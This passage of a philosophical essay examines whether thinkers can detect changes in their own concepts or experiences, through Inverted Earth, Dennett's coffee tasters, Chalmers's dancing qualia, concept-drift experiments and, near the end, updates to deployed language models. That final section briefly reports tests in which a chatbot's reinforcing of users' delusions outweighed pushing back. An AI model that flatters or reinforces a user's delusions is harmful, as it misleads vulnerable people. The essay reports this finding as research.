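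The answer is more convincing for Nora than for Ruth. While the man is borderline bald, he has a definite number of hairs, and we can describe his head completely without deciding whether to call him bald. We can likewise describe Nora's history of drinking each liquid without deciding which one her word refers to. We can describe Ruth's history in the same way, but how the tomato looks to her at a given moment seems to be a further, definite fact. A representationalist can deny this, but many people would see that denial as a reason to reject representationalism.

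Lycan was not troubled by the halfway look. He suggested that the change could be so slow that the human visual system, which cannot distinguish very small differences, would not register it. Similarly, a woman does not see her face age from day to day, but at sixty-five she can see that it has aged if she has a photograph of herself at fifteen. Slowness could explain why Ruth notices no change from one week to the next, but not why she finds no difference between today's tomato and one she remembers from Earth. To explain that, Lycan also needs her memory to have changed.

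Bartlett has a different objection. He imagines a woman called Kay who, before her abduction, has surgery that improves her visual system so that she can detect changes too gradual for anyone else to notice. If tomatoes slowly came to look green to her, she would at some point say that they look different than before. As with Bartlett's traveller with a photographic memory, an internalist could then explain the change by whatever in her body caused the remark. If only Kay's experience changed, her improved visual system is the explanation. If everyone's experience changes and only Kay can tell, the same bodily process presumably occurs in all of them.

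Lycan could reply that no possible creature would notice the change, but Bartlett thinks he would then have to explain why. Lycan could not say that the change is only a change in the traveller's relation to her surroundings, because Inverted Earth was supposed to make that idea plausible. He also could not restrict the claim to human beings, since externalism is meant to hold for anything with a mind.

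A defender of Lycan could deny that Kay would notice anything. The lenses cancel the reversed colours, so her visual system receives the same signals it would have received at home, and even better equipment would have no difference to detect. This seems a good reply to Bartlett's example, but it also shows that the limits of human eyesight don't explain Ruth's failure to notice.

### A change between one blink and the next

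If there is no good account of a gradual change, perhaps the look of tomatoes changes all at once. Block's principle then applies directly, and a representationalist has to say that Ruth's memory changes at the same moment, so she doesn't notice the difference. Macpherson argues that her memory could not change in this way.

She imagines a frequent flyer who travels between the two planets and wears the inverting lenses only on Inverted Earth. The flyer changes her lenses in a room painted a shade of grey that they do not affect. On one way of applying Tye's theory, the sky looks blue to her on Earth and yellow on Inverted Earth. She notices no difference, so her memory of the last sky must change during each journey. Suppose a journey from Earth is very short and she spends all of it picturing the sky she has just left. The picture would have to change from blue to yellow while she attended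 to it, without her being able to tell. Tye could not accept this, because he held that within a single setting "no unnoticeable changes in phenomenal character can occur".

He could say instead that the flyer's surroundings include both planets. But blue then causes her experience of the sky as often as yellow does, so on his theory the experience represents neither color. That leaves it unclear how the sky looks to her on either planet.

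Ruth makes only one journey, but Bain shows how the same problem arises for her. Suppose a tomato looks red to her. She blinks and pictures it for a moment, and when she opens her eyes her experience has just changed, so the tomato now looks green. She judges that it looks the same as before because she now misremembers it as having looked green. But her memory has also changed from red to green within a moment, and it is hard to see why she does not notice that change.

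Bain answers that failing to notice a change can mean two things. Ruth may form no judgement about whether her memory has changed, and he doubts that this needs explaining, since people do not monitor every memory. Or she may wrongly judge that her memory has stayed the same, because she is relying on a further memory, of what she was picturing a moment ago, which has also changed. Bain thinks this explanation can be repeated as often as necessary, until it reaches a memory about which she forms no judgement.

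This explains why each of her judgements is wrong. It is a less satisfying account of the flyer, who is attending to her picture of the sky the whole time. Bain has to allow that something the flyer is attending to can change greatly and quickly while she still believes it is the same. That amounts to rejecting Block's principle, at least for remembered experiences.

### Tye's second theory and Swampman

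Tye gave up the idea that tomatoes would come to look green because of the problem of the halfway look. In *Consciousness, Color, and Content* he proposed that an experience represents whatever would cause it in *optimal conditions*, roughly, conditions in which nothing has interfered with the perceiver. Inverting lenses are interference. If Ruth took hers out, red things would again cause the experience she now has of tomatoes, so that experience still represents red after fifty years. Tomatoes look to her as they always did, and she is right to report no change.

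Dretske's theory, which appeals to evolution, gives the same result but has trouble with Swampman, a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a human being that forms by chance in a swamp. Swampman has no ancestors, so on this theory nothing in him has the function of representing anything, and he has no conscious experiences. Dretske accepted this, but most philosophers find it absurd. *Inverted earth* reports that Tye had earlier held a mixed theory, on which evolution determines what our experiences represent, while Swampman's represent whatever normally causes them where he lives. Block replied in 1998 by imagining Swampman moved to Inverted Earth. The normal causes of his experiences would change there, so the problem about Ruth would arise for him too.

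Tye's theory of optimal conditions deals with this case, since lenses interfere with Swampman as much as with Ruth. But *Inverted earth* also describes a Swampman who comes into being on Inverted Earth with the lenses already in his eyes. Nobody put them there, so it is not obvious that they interfere. If they count as part of him, his experience of a green tomato represents green, even though his brain is in the same state as Ruth's when a tomato looks red to her. If they count as interference, Tye needs to explain why, since this Swampman has no earlier state or ancestry to set the standard.

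Macpherson finds a more serious difficulty in what Ruth believes about her own experience. Like Dretske, Tye thought that the meanings of Ruth's words would change on Inverted Earth even though her experiences would not. So after forty years she says "The tomato looks red" and means that it looks green. Tye's theory explains why she notices no change, but it also implies that the tomato looks red to her, so she is badly wrong about the experience she is having at that moment.

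One might reply that "looks red" does not directly describe the experience, and that Ruth truly says only that the tomato looks to her the way things of a certain colour usually look. Macpherson tests this reply by imagining a woman in a room where everything changes colour in quick succession, while a series of lenses compensates so that nothing seems to change. The woman talks to people outside by radio, so she still speaks their language. When she looks at a tomato and says that it looks red, she seems clearly right. But after she has spent a long time in the room, no single colour typically causes that experience, so she would be wrong if she meant only that the tomato looks the way red things typically look to her. Bain's account of colour concepts would avoid the problem, because it implies that Ruth's colour words could not change their meaning while her experiences stayed the same.

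### Two coffee tasters

Block's principle concerns whether someone whose experience changes will notice the change. *Quining Qualia* (Dennett, 1988) asks what someone has noticed when things suddenly seem different to her. Philosophers use *qualia* to mean the properties that make up what an experience is like. Dennett argues that nothing has the special features they attribute to qualia, such as being private and directly known to the person who has them.

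Dennett imagines waking up to find that the grass looks red and the sky yellow. A neurosurgeon could have caused this overnight by reversing the signals in the optic nerve, so that colours really do look different. Or the surgeon could have left those signals alone and reversed the connections the brain uses to compare today's colours with remembered ones. Grass would then look as it always did, but the patient would misremember how it used to look. The patient would be equally astonished in either case, and Dennett concludes that nobody could tell by introspection which operation had taken place.

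His best-known example is less dramatic. Chase and Sanborn are coffee tasters who have worked for about six years to keep the flavour of Maxwell House constant. Both used to love the coffee and no longer like it. Chase says that it tastes the same to him as ever, but that he has become a more sophisticated drinker and no longer enjoys that taste. Sanborn says that his standards are the same, but that something has gone wrong with his taste buds or nerves, so the coffee tastes different to him now.

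Either man could be wrong. The taste might have changed gradually for Chase while his standards stayed the same, and Sanborn's standards might have risen while he misremembered the old taste. Dennett compares Sanborn to an adult who returns to a childhood classroom and is surprised at how small the desks are. Her sense of what counts as large has grown with her, but she hasn't corrected her memory of the desks to match. For either man, the taste and the standards might also both have changed a little.

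Other people could gather evidence about whether the taste or the taster's reaction to it has changed. If Chase failed to recognise coffees, teas and wines in blind tastings with only minutes between sips, we would have little reason to trust his comparison across six years. If physiologists found a fault near the start of the pathway from Sanborn's taste buds, that would give his story some support. But Dennett thinks such tests can separate only the extreme cases. A taster's behaviour depends both on how the coffee tastes to him and on how he reacts to that taste, and the tests measure the combined result. The taster's own opinion also reflects that combined result, so he is no better placed than the people testing him, and usually worse, since he has not seen their data.

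Even complete knowledge of the brain might not settle whether a person's experience has changed. Suppose that surgeons cross the connections from Chase's taste buds so that sugar tastes salty, and that he adapts until he behaves exactly as he did before the operation. Physiologists trace his recovery to a change in how his brain compares present tastes with remembered ones. Perhaps sugar still tastes salty to him and he now misremembers how it used to taste. Or perhaps the comparison happens before the conscious taste arises, so that sugar tastes sweet to him again. Dennett argues that the physiological facts fit both descriptions and that Chase can't tell which is true either.

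Something similar happens to real people who wear lenses that turn the world upside down. Bartlett notes that they are disoriented for a while, then adapt so well that things seem normal, and are disoriented again when they take the lenses off. They notice both sudden changes, as Block's principle would lead us to expect. But when a wearer says after adapting that things seem normal, she might mean that the world looks upright again, or that she no longer minds that it looks upside down. Harman assumed that people would adapt to colour-inverting lenses in much the same way. If they did, a wearer's report that tomatoes seemed normal again would be ambiguous in the same way.

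Defenders of qualia can object that there may be a fact about how sugar tastes to Chase even if nobody can find out whether it tastes salty to him. Dennett's conclusion requires the assumption that such facts must always be discoverable, which many philosophers reject. Dennett himself describes his thought experiments as intensifying a "verificationist" argument. He expects some readers to insist that they at least know how things are with them right now, and replies that this knowledge is worth little if it implies nothing about whether Chase or Sanborn is right.

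His reply is fair about the tasters, but it leaves Block's principle largely intact. Block is talking about changes that happen quickly in front of someone who is awake, when there is much less time for memory or standards to shift. The tasters' change took six years, and Sanborn admits he can detect no difference from one day to the next. The surgeon operates while the patient is asleep. Dennett's examples are a stronger objection when Block applies what Ruth says to a period of fifty years, because her judgement that tomatoes look as they always did is then no better supported than Chase's judgement about the coffee.

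### A switch between red and blue

In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), David Chalmers described a large, fast change in experience that the person having it could not notice. He thought such a change so implausible that we should reject any theory that allows it.

Suppose silicon chips could do exactly what neurons do, but a brain made of them would have different experiences. An apple that looks red to Chalmers, for example, would look blue to his silicon copy. Now imagine a series of brains between his and the copy's, with chips in place of 10 per cent of the neurons, then 20 per cent, and so on. Red and blue are so different that somewhere in the series two neighbouring brains must have noticeably different experiences. Surgeons could build the silicon circuit that makes the difference between those two brains, install it beside the corresponding neurons in one person's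 head, and add a switch that transfers control between the neurons and the circuit.

Flipping the switch makes the apple in front of the person look blue instead of red, or at least noticeably different. But the chips do the same work as the neurons they replace, so the rest of the brain carries on exactly as it would have done. The person does not flinch, stop talking or say that something strange has happened. Someone could flip the switch back and forth so that the colours "dance" before her eyes, and she would go on calmly describing a red apple. Chalmers concludes that the experience would in fact stay the same, because brains whose parts do the same work have the same experience, whatever the parts are made of.

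In a similar case, where experience slowly disappears, John Searle had suggested that the patient might realise what was happening but be unable to say so. He would want to cry out that he was going blind, but would hear his own voice report seeing a red object. Chalmers replies that this thought could not occur anywhere in the brain, since every part is doing what it would have done if the patient had noticed nothing.

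Chalmers allows in his 1995 paper that unnoticed dancing may be logically possible, though only just, whereas Bartlett cites Chalmers's 1996 book as showing that such rapid switching would be incoherent. Mogensen explains in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that Chalmers's conclusion is about what the laws of nature permit. So Chalmers's critics need only show that the dancing is less implausible than he thinks.

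Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, argues that introspection could miss a real difference in experience. He finds this "not at all absurd" if what comes back to the front of the brain is exactly the same after the switch as before it. The point is strong because Chalmers stipulates that nothing in the brain's processing changes, including whatever processing introspection involves. On any theory that ties judgements to such processing, it follows that the person won't notice a change. Someone who thinks that experience also depends on what the brain is made of should expect introspection to miss the change.

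Evidence about real people helps the critics less. In change blindness, people miss a change because they are distracted, their view is interrupted or the change is very slow, but Chalmers's subject is staring at the apple when the switch flips. Some blind people deny that they are blind and appear to believe that they can see, which is a very large mistake about their own experience. Chalmers answers that their ability to form beliefs is impaired, and that he claims only that rational people who are paying attention can notice large changes.

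Chalmers also thinks that without this claim, we could not trust our experience from one moment to the next. The molecules in a person's brain are constantly changing while its parts go on doing the same jobs. If experience depended on such details, the colours we experience might be changing now without our knowing. He says we dismiss this possibility because we accept that "when one's experiences change significantly, one can notice the change". A critic could say that replacing one molecule with another of the same kind matters much less than replacing neurons with silicon, though Chalmers sees no principled reason to draw the line there. Still, our need for the principle to answer a sceptic is a motive for believing it rather than evidence that it is true.

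Chalmers suggests that surgeons might one day perform the experiment on him. He predicts that he would report a constant shade of red and become even more convinced of his theory, although he admits that this would not prove it. Schwitzgebel could make the same prediction, because he thinks Chalmers would say the apple had kept looking red whether or not it had.

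## Which records can expose a change

Ruth would report that tomatoes look as they always did whether or not that was true, so she needs to check her present impression against something else. Another memory may not be enough. Ludwig Wittgenstein argued in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that checking one memory against another can amount to no check at all.

In section 258 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein imagines someone who keeps a diary of a certain sensation and writes "S" whenever it occurs. The diarist can't define "S", and nobody else can observe the sensation, so he begins by concentrating on it and trying to fix the connection in his memory. When he writes "S" again a month later, he has nothing to go on except that this seems to be the same sensation. Wittgenstein comments that "whatever is going to seem right to me is right", and concludes that it makes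 no sense to talk about being right here.

Section 265 deals with the reply that one memory can confirm another. A traveller who is unsure when his train leaves might picture the page of the timetable. But if he can't test the picture, it can't confirm the time he remembered. Wittgenstein compares him to someone who buys several copies of the morning paper to check that a story is true, when the copies would all agree even if the story were false.

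Wittgenstein wanted to show that the diarist's "S" has no meaning, which many philosophers dispute. Someone who suspects that her own concepts have changed needs only the weaker claim that a check is worthless if it would give the same result with or without a change. If Tye is right about Ruth's memory, the move altered both her belief that tomatoes used to look red and her mental picture of her mother's kitchen, so their agreement is no evidence that her concepts stayed the same.

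A. J. Ayer objected in 1954 that a traveller who checks his memory of a train against the printed timetable still has to trust his eyes. Every check ends with someone recognising something, and no one can check every act of recognition. Ayer is right about that, but misremembering the train doesn't make the traveller misread the timetable. Two memories can also be independent enough for one to check the other. If he remembers a five o'clock train and also remembers that he always caught it after a meeting that ended at six, he can tell that at least one memory is wrong without looking at the timetable.

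### Kripke's "quus"

A written list of a person's past uses of a word does not change along with her memory. Saul Kripke argued in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) that even a complete list would leave open what she meant. In his example, he has never added numbers as large as 57 until someone asks him for 68 + 57, and he answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" he used to mean "quus", a function that gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. If so, he should have answered 5, and his answer of 125 shows that he has changed the meaning of "plus" without noticing. Every sum he did in the past fits both meanings.

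One could reply that he would have said 125 if anyone had asked him earlier. Kripke answers that people are also disposed to make mistakes, and that some numbers are too long for anyone to add in a lifetime, so what people would say is a poor guide to what they mean. His sceptic concludes that no fact about him, in his behaviour or his mind, made it true that he meant addition.

Someone who wants to detect a change in her concepts can set aside the sceptic's conclusion, but his example still matters. If she judges a stock of old cases again and agrees with all her earlier judgments, her old and new concepts may still differ on cases outside the stock. Disagreement is not quite conclusive either. A buyer who called only wide seats "sofas" until 2020 and has since included narrower ones might have been following a single strange rule all along, under which narrower seats count only from 2020.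 Nobody would seriously believe this of a real buyer, but it shows that stored cases are direct evidence of a change in how someone applies a word and only indirect evidence about what she means by it.

### Words, samples and labelled cases

Records differ in what they keep fixed. The table compares four kinds of record, using Nora's word "water" and a furniture buyer whose cut-off for "sofa" has moved.

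| Record | What it keeps fixed | If the buyer's cut-off has moved | If only the reference of Nora's word has changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A word, such as "sofa" on an old list | The spelling | She reads it with her new concept and agrees | She reads it with her new concept and agrees |
| A description in other words | Whatever those other words still mean | It may conflict with her new use | It fits both liquids |
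| A sample without a verdict | The thing itself | She sorts it the new way and has no old verdict to compare | It looks and tastes right, but a chemist could test it |
| A labelled case: a sample with her old verdict | The thing and the verdict | Her new verdict may differ from the old one | Her verdicts agree, but a chemist could test the sample |

The teacher's diary contained a word and a description. "Essays outstanding" agreed with her new concept, and "Miller's in at last" did not.

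Philosophers have discussed notebooks mainly through Otto, a character Andy Clark and David Chalmers introduced in 1998. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he will need to know. Clark and Chalmers hold that the notebook does for him what memory does for other people and is part of his mind. Carter and Kallestrup, in *Extended Cognition and Propositional Memory*, examine whether Otto remembers what he reads there or learns it afresh. They contrast two other characters, Joggo and Memo. Joggo has forgotten his computer password but recognises it at once when the helpdesk tells him it is 1245. He remembers it, because hearing it revives something he had stored. Memo reads his classmates' names in an old yearbook, but he had kept none of them in his head, so he only relearns them.

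Relearning something from a record can be an advantage to someone looking for a change in her concepts. The names in Memo's yearbook do not depend on his present state, whereas Joggo's feeling of recognition comes from a mind that may have changed. If Clark and Chalmers are right, consulting a notebook might count as reflection, and Otto could then discover a change by reflection alone. But a notebook consists mostly of words, and Otto reads them with whatever concepts he has that day. An AI agent does the same when it reads notes left by an earlier version of itself.

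### Ruth's paint chip

Suppose that before the move, Ruth wrote "the colour of tomatoes" on the back of a red paint chip, and that Block's scientists overlook the chip in her pocket.

At her first breakfast on Inverted Earth, the lenses make the green tomato look red and the red chip she brought look green. The chip doesn't match the tomato, but it does match the grass outside, which is also red and looks green to her. If she had brought only a notebook with the sentence "Tomatoes are red", she would have read it every morning for fifty years and agreed with it. If the chip had no label, she would have had to remember what it was a sample of.

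She now knows that something is wrong, but not what. The paint may have changed colour, someone may have swapped the chip, or the tomatoes may be unlike the ones at home. She can remove the lenses to check whether her eyes are causing the mismatch. The chip and the grass then both look red and the tomato looks green. The chip still matches the grass and not the tomato, so her eyes can't be the cause.

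The chip is less useful for settling the dispute between Block and his opponents. The mismatch is already there on the first morning, when everyone agrees that neither her concept of red nor her experience has changed. Fifty years later she would find the same mismatch, whichever side is right about how tomatoes look to her by then. The chip shows that tomatoes here differ in colour from the ones she grew up with. She needs a theory of content to infer from this that her concept or her experience has changed.

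The chip would also fail to reveal a change only in her. Suppose Ruth had stayed on Earth and a surgeon had reversed her colour signals overnight. In the morning, the chip and the tomatoes would both look green to her, so they would still match. A chip labelled "red" could reveal the change at first, because she would want to call it green. Once she had learned to call that look "red", as people in the inverted-spectrum stories do, her description would match the label again.

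Chase and Sanborn, the coffee tasters, would have the same trouble with a tin of Maxwell House that had somehow stayed fresh for six years. If they tasted it beside a new tin and found no difference, they would know that the coffee had not changed. They still would not know whether the way it tasted to them or their standards had changed, because any change in them would affect both cups.

### Two hundred sofas

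The next example, with invented numbers, is a change of application. In 2016 the furniture buyer photographed 200 seats and recorded each one's width and whether she called it a sofa. At the time, she used the word for seats wider than about 140 centimetres. By 2026 her cut-off has dropped to about 125 centimetres without her noticing. Of the 200 seats, 26 have widths between the two cut-offs.

An assistant shows her the photographs again in a new order, with the old verdicts and widths covered. She gives a different verdict on 34 of them, or 17 per cent. That figure alone is little evidence of a change, because people contradict themselves about borderline cases even when nothing has changed. But she had also sorted the same photographs twice in 2016, a week apart, and had changed her mind about only 12 of them, or 6 per cent. The difference is 11 percentage points, with a sampling error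 of about 3 points, so a gap that large would be very unlikely if the two rates were really equal.

The direction of the changes is even better evidence. Of the 34 changed verdicts, 29 went from "not a sofa" to "sofa". If her cut-off had not moved, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and the chance of 29 or more going this way would be about 1 in 50,000. Most of the 29 items are between 125 and 140 centimetres wide, so the assistant can see roughly where the cut-off used to be and where it is now.

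A week may be too short for a fair baseline, since she could have remembered some of her answers. The assistant can have her sort the photographs again a month later. If she has only become more careless, her two sets of verdicts from 2026 will disagree with each other about as often as they disagree with the set from 2016.

The test also depends on which seats she photographed. If they had all been dining chairs and three-seaters, none would have fallen between the two cut-offs, and she would have found only noise.

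Even with a clear result, she cannot tell what has changed. She may have a new concept of a sofa or, as Sawyer would say, the old concept and a worse grasp of it. She may have learned that the trade now sells narrower sofas. The seats may look wider to her on a new screen. Asking her to estimate their widths would test the last explanation, and comparing her verdicts with other buyers' would help test the rest.

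### A bottle from Earth

Suppose Nora's abductors also brought along a sealed bottle from her kitchen that she had labelled "Water, 3 March 1986". In 2006 she opens it, tastes it and says it is water, which agrees with the label. If she repeated the buyer's test with 200 bottles of water, vinegar, lamp oil and other liquids, she would change her verdict no more often than if she had spent the twenty years on Earth. When only the reference of a word has changed, the thinker sorts every case as she did before, so her verdicts don't reveal the change.

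The bottle is still useful because it contains some of the old liquid. A chemist on Twin Earth could find H2O in the bottle and XYZ in Nora's tap, and would tell her that the bottle does not contain water. She could not have discovered the difference from a list of her old thoughts about water. She would then have to work out whether someone had refilled the bottle, the supply to her tap had changed, or she had moved. If she correctly concluded that she had moved, she would still need externalism to infer that her concept had changed.

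Chemical tests can't reveal the difference when it lies in what a community counts as a sofa or as arthritis. The thinker then has to find out how her former community uses the word. The American who moved to Britain wouldn't discover the change by asking her British neighbours to point out some chicory, since she now uses the word as they do. She would have to write to a cousin in Ohio or find an American cookbook with pictures.

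### Blue dots

*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, *Science*, 2018) describes an experiment in which students saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, in shades from very purple to very blue. They pressed one key if they judged a dot to be blue and another if they did not. For one group, half the dots came from the blue half of the range throughout. For the other group, the share was also half for the first 200 dots, then fell in steps to 6 per cent, where it stayed from the 351st dot to the end. A computer recorded the exact colour of every dot along with the student's answer, producing a set of labelled cases that people seldom keep for themselves.

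In the group with a steady mix, students treated each shade at the end almost exactly as they had at the beginning. That group provides the baseline for ordinary inconsistency. In the other group, students came to call shades from the middle of the range "blue" that they had earlier called "not blue". The first study had only 21 participants, but six more studies gave similar results:

- A warning that blue dots would become rarer did not prevent the shift (39 participants).
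- Nor did an instruction to treat each colour the same way if it came up again, even with a bonus of $10 for the five most consistent people (91 participants in four groups).
- The shift was about as large when blue dots became rare all at once as when they did so gradually (37 participants).
- When blue dots became more common, the category shrank (22 participants).
- As threatening faces became rarer, people judged more of the milder faces to be threats (48 participants).
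- As unethical research proposals became rarer, people rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

The bonus may have had some effect. Levari and colleagues estimated that the shift was smaller among people who could win it than among those who received no instruction. Oddly, the shift was larger among those who received only the instruction.

In the dot studies, Levari and colleagues report only which keys people pressed, so the results do not show directly whether anyone noticed the change. The study with the bonus gives some evidence that people did not. Anyone who wanted the money and could tell that their use of "blue" was drifting had a reason to correct it, but as a group they did not correct it fully. Seeing the old dots again would have made the task easy, but they had none to look at.

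It is less clear that the students' concept of blue changed. Levari and colleagues themselves point out that a shopper ought to call speckled bananas "ripe" when yellow ones become scarce. The students may have used "blue" all along to mean something like "bluer than most of these", and so applied the same rule to a changing set of dots. Levari's 2022 work partly supports this. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, report that the effect shrank or disappeared when the rarer category also gained more extreme examples, so that ambiguous items kept their relative position. They add that nobody knows whether the shift lasts or depends only on what a person has just seen.

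Some evidence also suggests that the change affects more than which word people choose. A conference abstract, *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, reports two experiments that reproduced the colour shift. It also reports a task in which people judged how similar the colours were without naming them, and these judgements too depended on whether the colours came equally from both categories or mostly from one. If that result holds up, the change may partly be in how the colours look relative to one another.

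### Repeating the dot experiment

In the best repetition of the colour experiment, feedback reversed the effect. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, registered their plan in advance and analysed data from 51 people who did the task online. Each person did it once without feedback and once with the computer marking every answer right or wrong, using the midpoint of the colour range as the standard. When the share of blue dots dropped from 50 to 10 per cent, people called more of the ambiguous dots blue without feedback, as in the original study, and fewer with it. Their ability to tell the shades apart stayed about the same, so the change was in their cut-off for calling a dot blue.

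The feedback moved the cut-off even though it showed people the right answer after each dot. Lyu and colleagues suggest that it drew attention to a different kind of mistake. Without feedback, a person may notice that she keeps answering "not blue" and compensate by calling more dots blue. With feedback, she sees that most of her mistakes are dots she wrongly called blue, and becomes stricter. Some people kept the stricter cut-off in the later task without feedback. In a second experiment, with rounded and bumpy shapes, the category widened only for people who did the task without feedback first.

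The effect is less dependable outside colour. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, asked novices and medical professionals to pick out abnormal blood cells. With feedback, both groups became stricter as the abnormal cells grew rarer, though the professionals changed less. Without feedback, neither group showed much of this shift. The researchers also reviewed earlier work and found the widening robust for colours and sounds when people have neither feedback nor advance knowledge of how common the target is. In studies that asked whether two photographs showed the same face, results ranged from a clear widening to none.

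Speerforck, Jürgensen and colleagues (2024), in *'Concept creep' in perceptions of mental illness*, had 138 students decide whether each of 240 short descriptions of a person indicated mental illness. As clear cases became rarer, students counted somewhat more of the remaining descriptions as illness. The effect was small and only just statistically significant (p = 0.02), and the researchers calculated that a study of that size had about a 65 per cent chance of detecting it.

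A study of 419 young women found that seeing more and more thin bodies made them more likely to call ambiguous bodies overweight. In 2024, Clearer Thinking, which runs replications of published psychology studies, found no significant effect when it repeated the study with 201 women. It does not regard this as strong evidence against the original claim, because the women whose mix of pictures changed saw very few bodies in the range where the effect was most likely to occur. The buyer would have had the same problem if she had photographed only dining chairs and three-seaters, and nothing in between.

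Albrecht and Spektor also trained a small neural network on a sequence in which one category became rare. The network came to favour the common category, the opposite of what people did in the original experiments. But the network learned from correct labels, so this difference is less surprising given how feedback affects people.

### Opinions people no longer remember having

The dot experiments lasted a single session, and people had no reason to memorise their answers. An older experiment tested memory for opinions over a longer period. According to PsyBlog's *Our Secret Attitude Changes*, George Goethals and Richard Reckman (1973) asked high-school students for their views on a range of social issues, including bussing children to school to promote racial integration. A couple of weeks later, the students came back to discuss bussing in small groups. In some groups, one member worked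 for the experimenters and argued persuasively against the view the others had expressed.

Many of the students in those groups changed their minds. When Goethals and Reckman then asked them to recall their original answers, they tended to give answers close to their new opinions. Students who had not faced the persuasive arguments recalled their old answers fairly accurately. The result fits the view that people partly rebuild a memory when they recall it. The experimenters could identify the error only because they had kept the first questionnaires. Wood (1982), in *The retrieval of attitude relevant information from memory*, cites a 1970 experiment by Bem and McConnell as evidence that people tend to recall their earlier attitudes as similar to their present ones, even after a recent change.

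These students changed their opinion about bussing, but presumably not their concept of it. The experiment is still relevant because it shows that memory can fail as a record of one's own earlier state of mind within two weeks, even in healthy people who have not moved to another planet. A student who relied on memory would have found that his old and new opinions agreed, much as Nora does when she compares her thoughts about water.

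The same student would have seen the difference at once if he had had his first questionnaire in front of him, though he might still have wondered whether he had misread the question or ticked the wrong box. Greenwald (1975) describes a similar experiment by Ross and Shulman. People stated their attitudes and wrote an essay a week later. Just before measuring their attitudes for the last time, the experimenters reminded some of them of their first answers. Ross and Shulman were testing two theories of why attitudes change, so they looked at how the reminder affected the final attitude. That is a separate question from whether people who see their old answers believe they have changed.

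## What an update changes in a deployed language model

A language model computes its answers from a very large set of numbers called *weights*, which its developer sets by training it on text. An *update* changes the weights, either because the developer has trained the old model further (*fine-tuning*) or because it has replaced the model with a separately trained one. An update may also bring new instructions, which the developer or an operator places before every conversation and which can change the answers even if the weights stay the same. *Who Drifted* (2026) imitates a silent policy change by giving an unchanged scoring model stricter instructions.

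Users may not hear about these changes. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing business systems, describes a travel assistant that has listed non-stop flights first for months, as instructed. After an unannounced update, it occasionally fails to do so. No error message appears, and the company finds out weeks later from falling satisfaction scores.

Suppose a woman called Dana has used one assistant since March, and its developer updates it in September. The update preserves the transcripts of her conversations, a memory file of notes the assistant saved about her, the model's name, and perhaps some stored vectors, which are lists of numbers that software uses to find the right note. It normally doesn't preserve the old model's internal activity, the intermediate numbers the model computed while reading and writing. When the new version reads a transcript from March, it computes its own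 activity from scratch, so it learns about the past from a written record, as Memo does from his old yearbook.

A deployed model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared tests of ChatGPT-5 from early October 2025 with tests that another team had run in mid-August, using the same 14 opening prompts and the same model name. In August, harmful behaviour such as reinforcing a delusion outweighed helpful behaviour such as pushing back by roughly ten to one. In October, helpful behaviour outweighed harmful behaviour by about as much. The name ended in "latest", so OpenAI could point it to a newer version. Behaviour may also change under a label that is supposed to fix the version. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that one component of a model's bias halved between June and August under such a label, while a related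 component did not change. It concludes that "pinned weights are not pinned behavior", since the provider can still change the software that runs them.

### Whether a model's words are about anything

An update can change what a model's words refer to only if they already refer to something. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) compare two strings that look alike. Ants crossing the sand happen to trace the shape of "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", but their trail isn't about anyone. A student named Luke texts the same sentence after reading it in a very short article. Luke is wrong, because Gödel proved this, but he is wrong about Peano. His word therefore refers to Peano, even though his only substantial belief about the man is false.

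Mandelkern and Linzen argue that Luke differs from the ants because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. A language model trained on the same article receives the name with the same history. So a model's word "apple" could refer to apples even if the model has only ever seen text and has never touched or tasted one. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved that it does refer. They think that depends on whether the model counts as a member of the community.

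One reason to doubt that a language model belongs to a speech community is that members draw certain inferences, for example from "this is an elm" to "this is a tree". Mandelkern and Linzen answer that connections between words are exactly what a language model learns. A more serious reason is that membership may require a deferential intention. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) points out that Kripke, a founder of externalism, thought a speaker who borrows a name from others has to intend to use it for whatever they use it for. Mandelkern and Linzen allow that some thin, implicit intention like this may be necessary, and leave open whether models have it. They only warn against demanding more of a model than of a child, who can refer to things without being able to explain what a speech community is.

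Other externalists differ on which AI systems' words refer and why. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), also hold that the words of AI systems refer, but think the standard externalist theories are too closely fitted to humans to apply unchanged. Patrick Butlin defended reference for chatbots but not for plain language models. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald deny that models belong to our speech community but still think their words refer, because the models are sensitive to whether the text they learn from is intelligible.

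The objection from intentions seems the hardest to answer, because it depends on what an intention is, not on a model's output. If the sceptics are right, a model's words don't refer to anything, so an update can't change what they refer to. An update could still change how the model sorts things, since it separates harmful requests from harmless ones whether or not its word "harmful" means anything.

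### Nora's case reversed

An update changes a model internally but leaves its surroundings the same, which is the reverse of what happened to Nora. If externalists are right about models, an update usually won't change what the model's words refer to. The old and new versions both learned "water" from people who use it for H2O, and differences between their weights don't alter that history.

There could be exceptions. If a British supermarket fine-tuned an American model on its own product descriptions, the model's word "chicory" might come to refer to the leaf the British call chicory. Even then, it is unclear what the word referred to before the fine-tuning, because ordinary training text contains both uses. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that a model may belong to many speech communities at once, and that this could leave the reference of its words indeterminate. The closest parallel to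 Nora would be a model that stays in service for years without updates while the people around it come to use a word for something else.

An update can cause a change of application or a change of internal code, because both are changes in the model itself. It could change phenomenal character only if there is something it is like to be a language model. That is disputed, and none of the measurements below bear on it. If models did have experiences, Block and his opponents would have less to disagree about here than in Ruth's case. Her brain stayed the same, but an update changes the model internally, and both sides can accept that a change inside a thinker may change how things seem to it.

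### The same papers, judged by a later version

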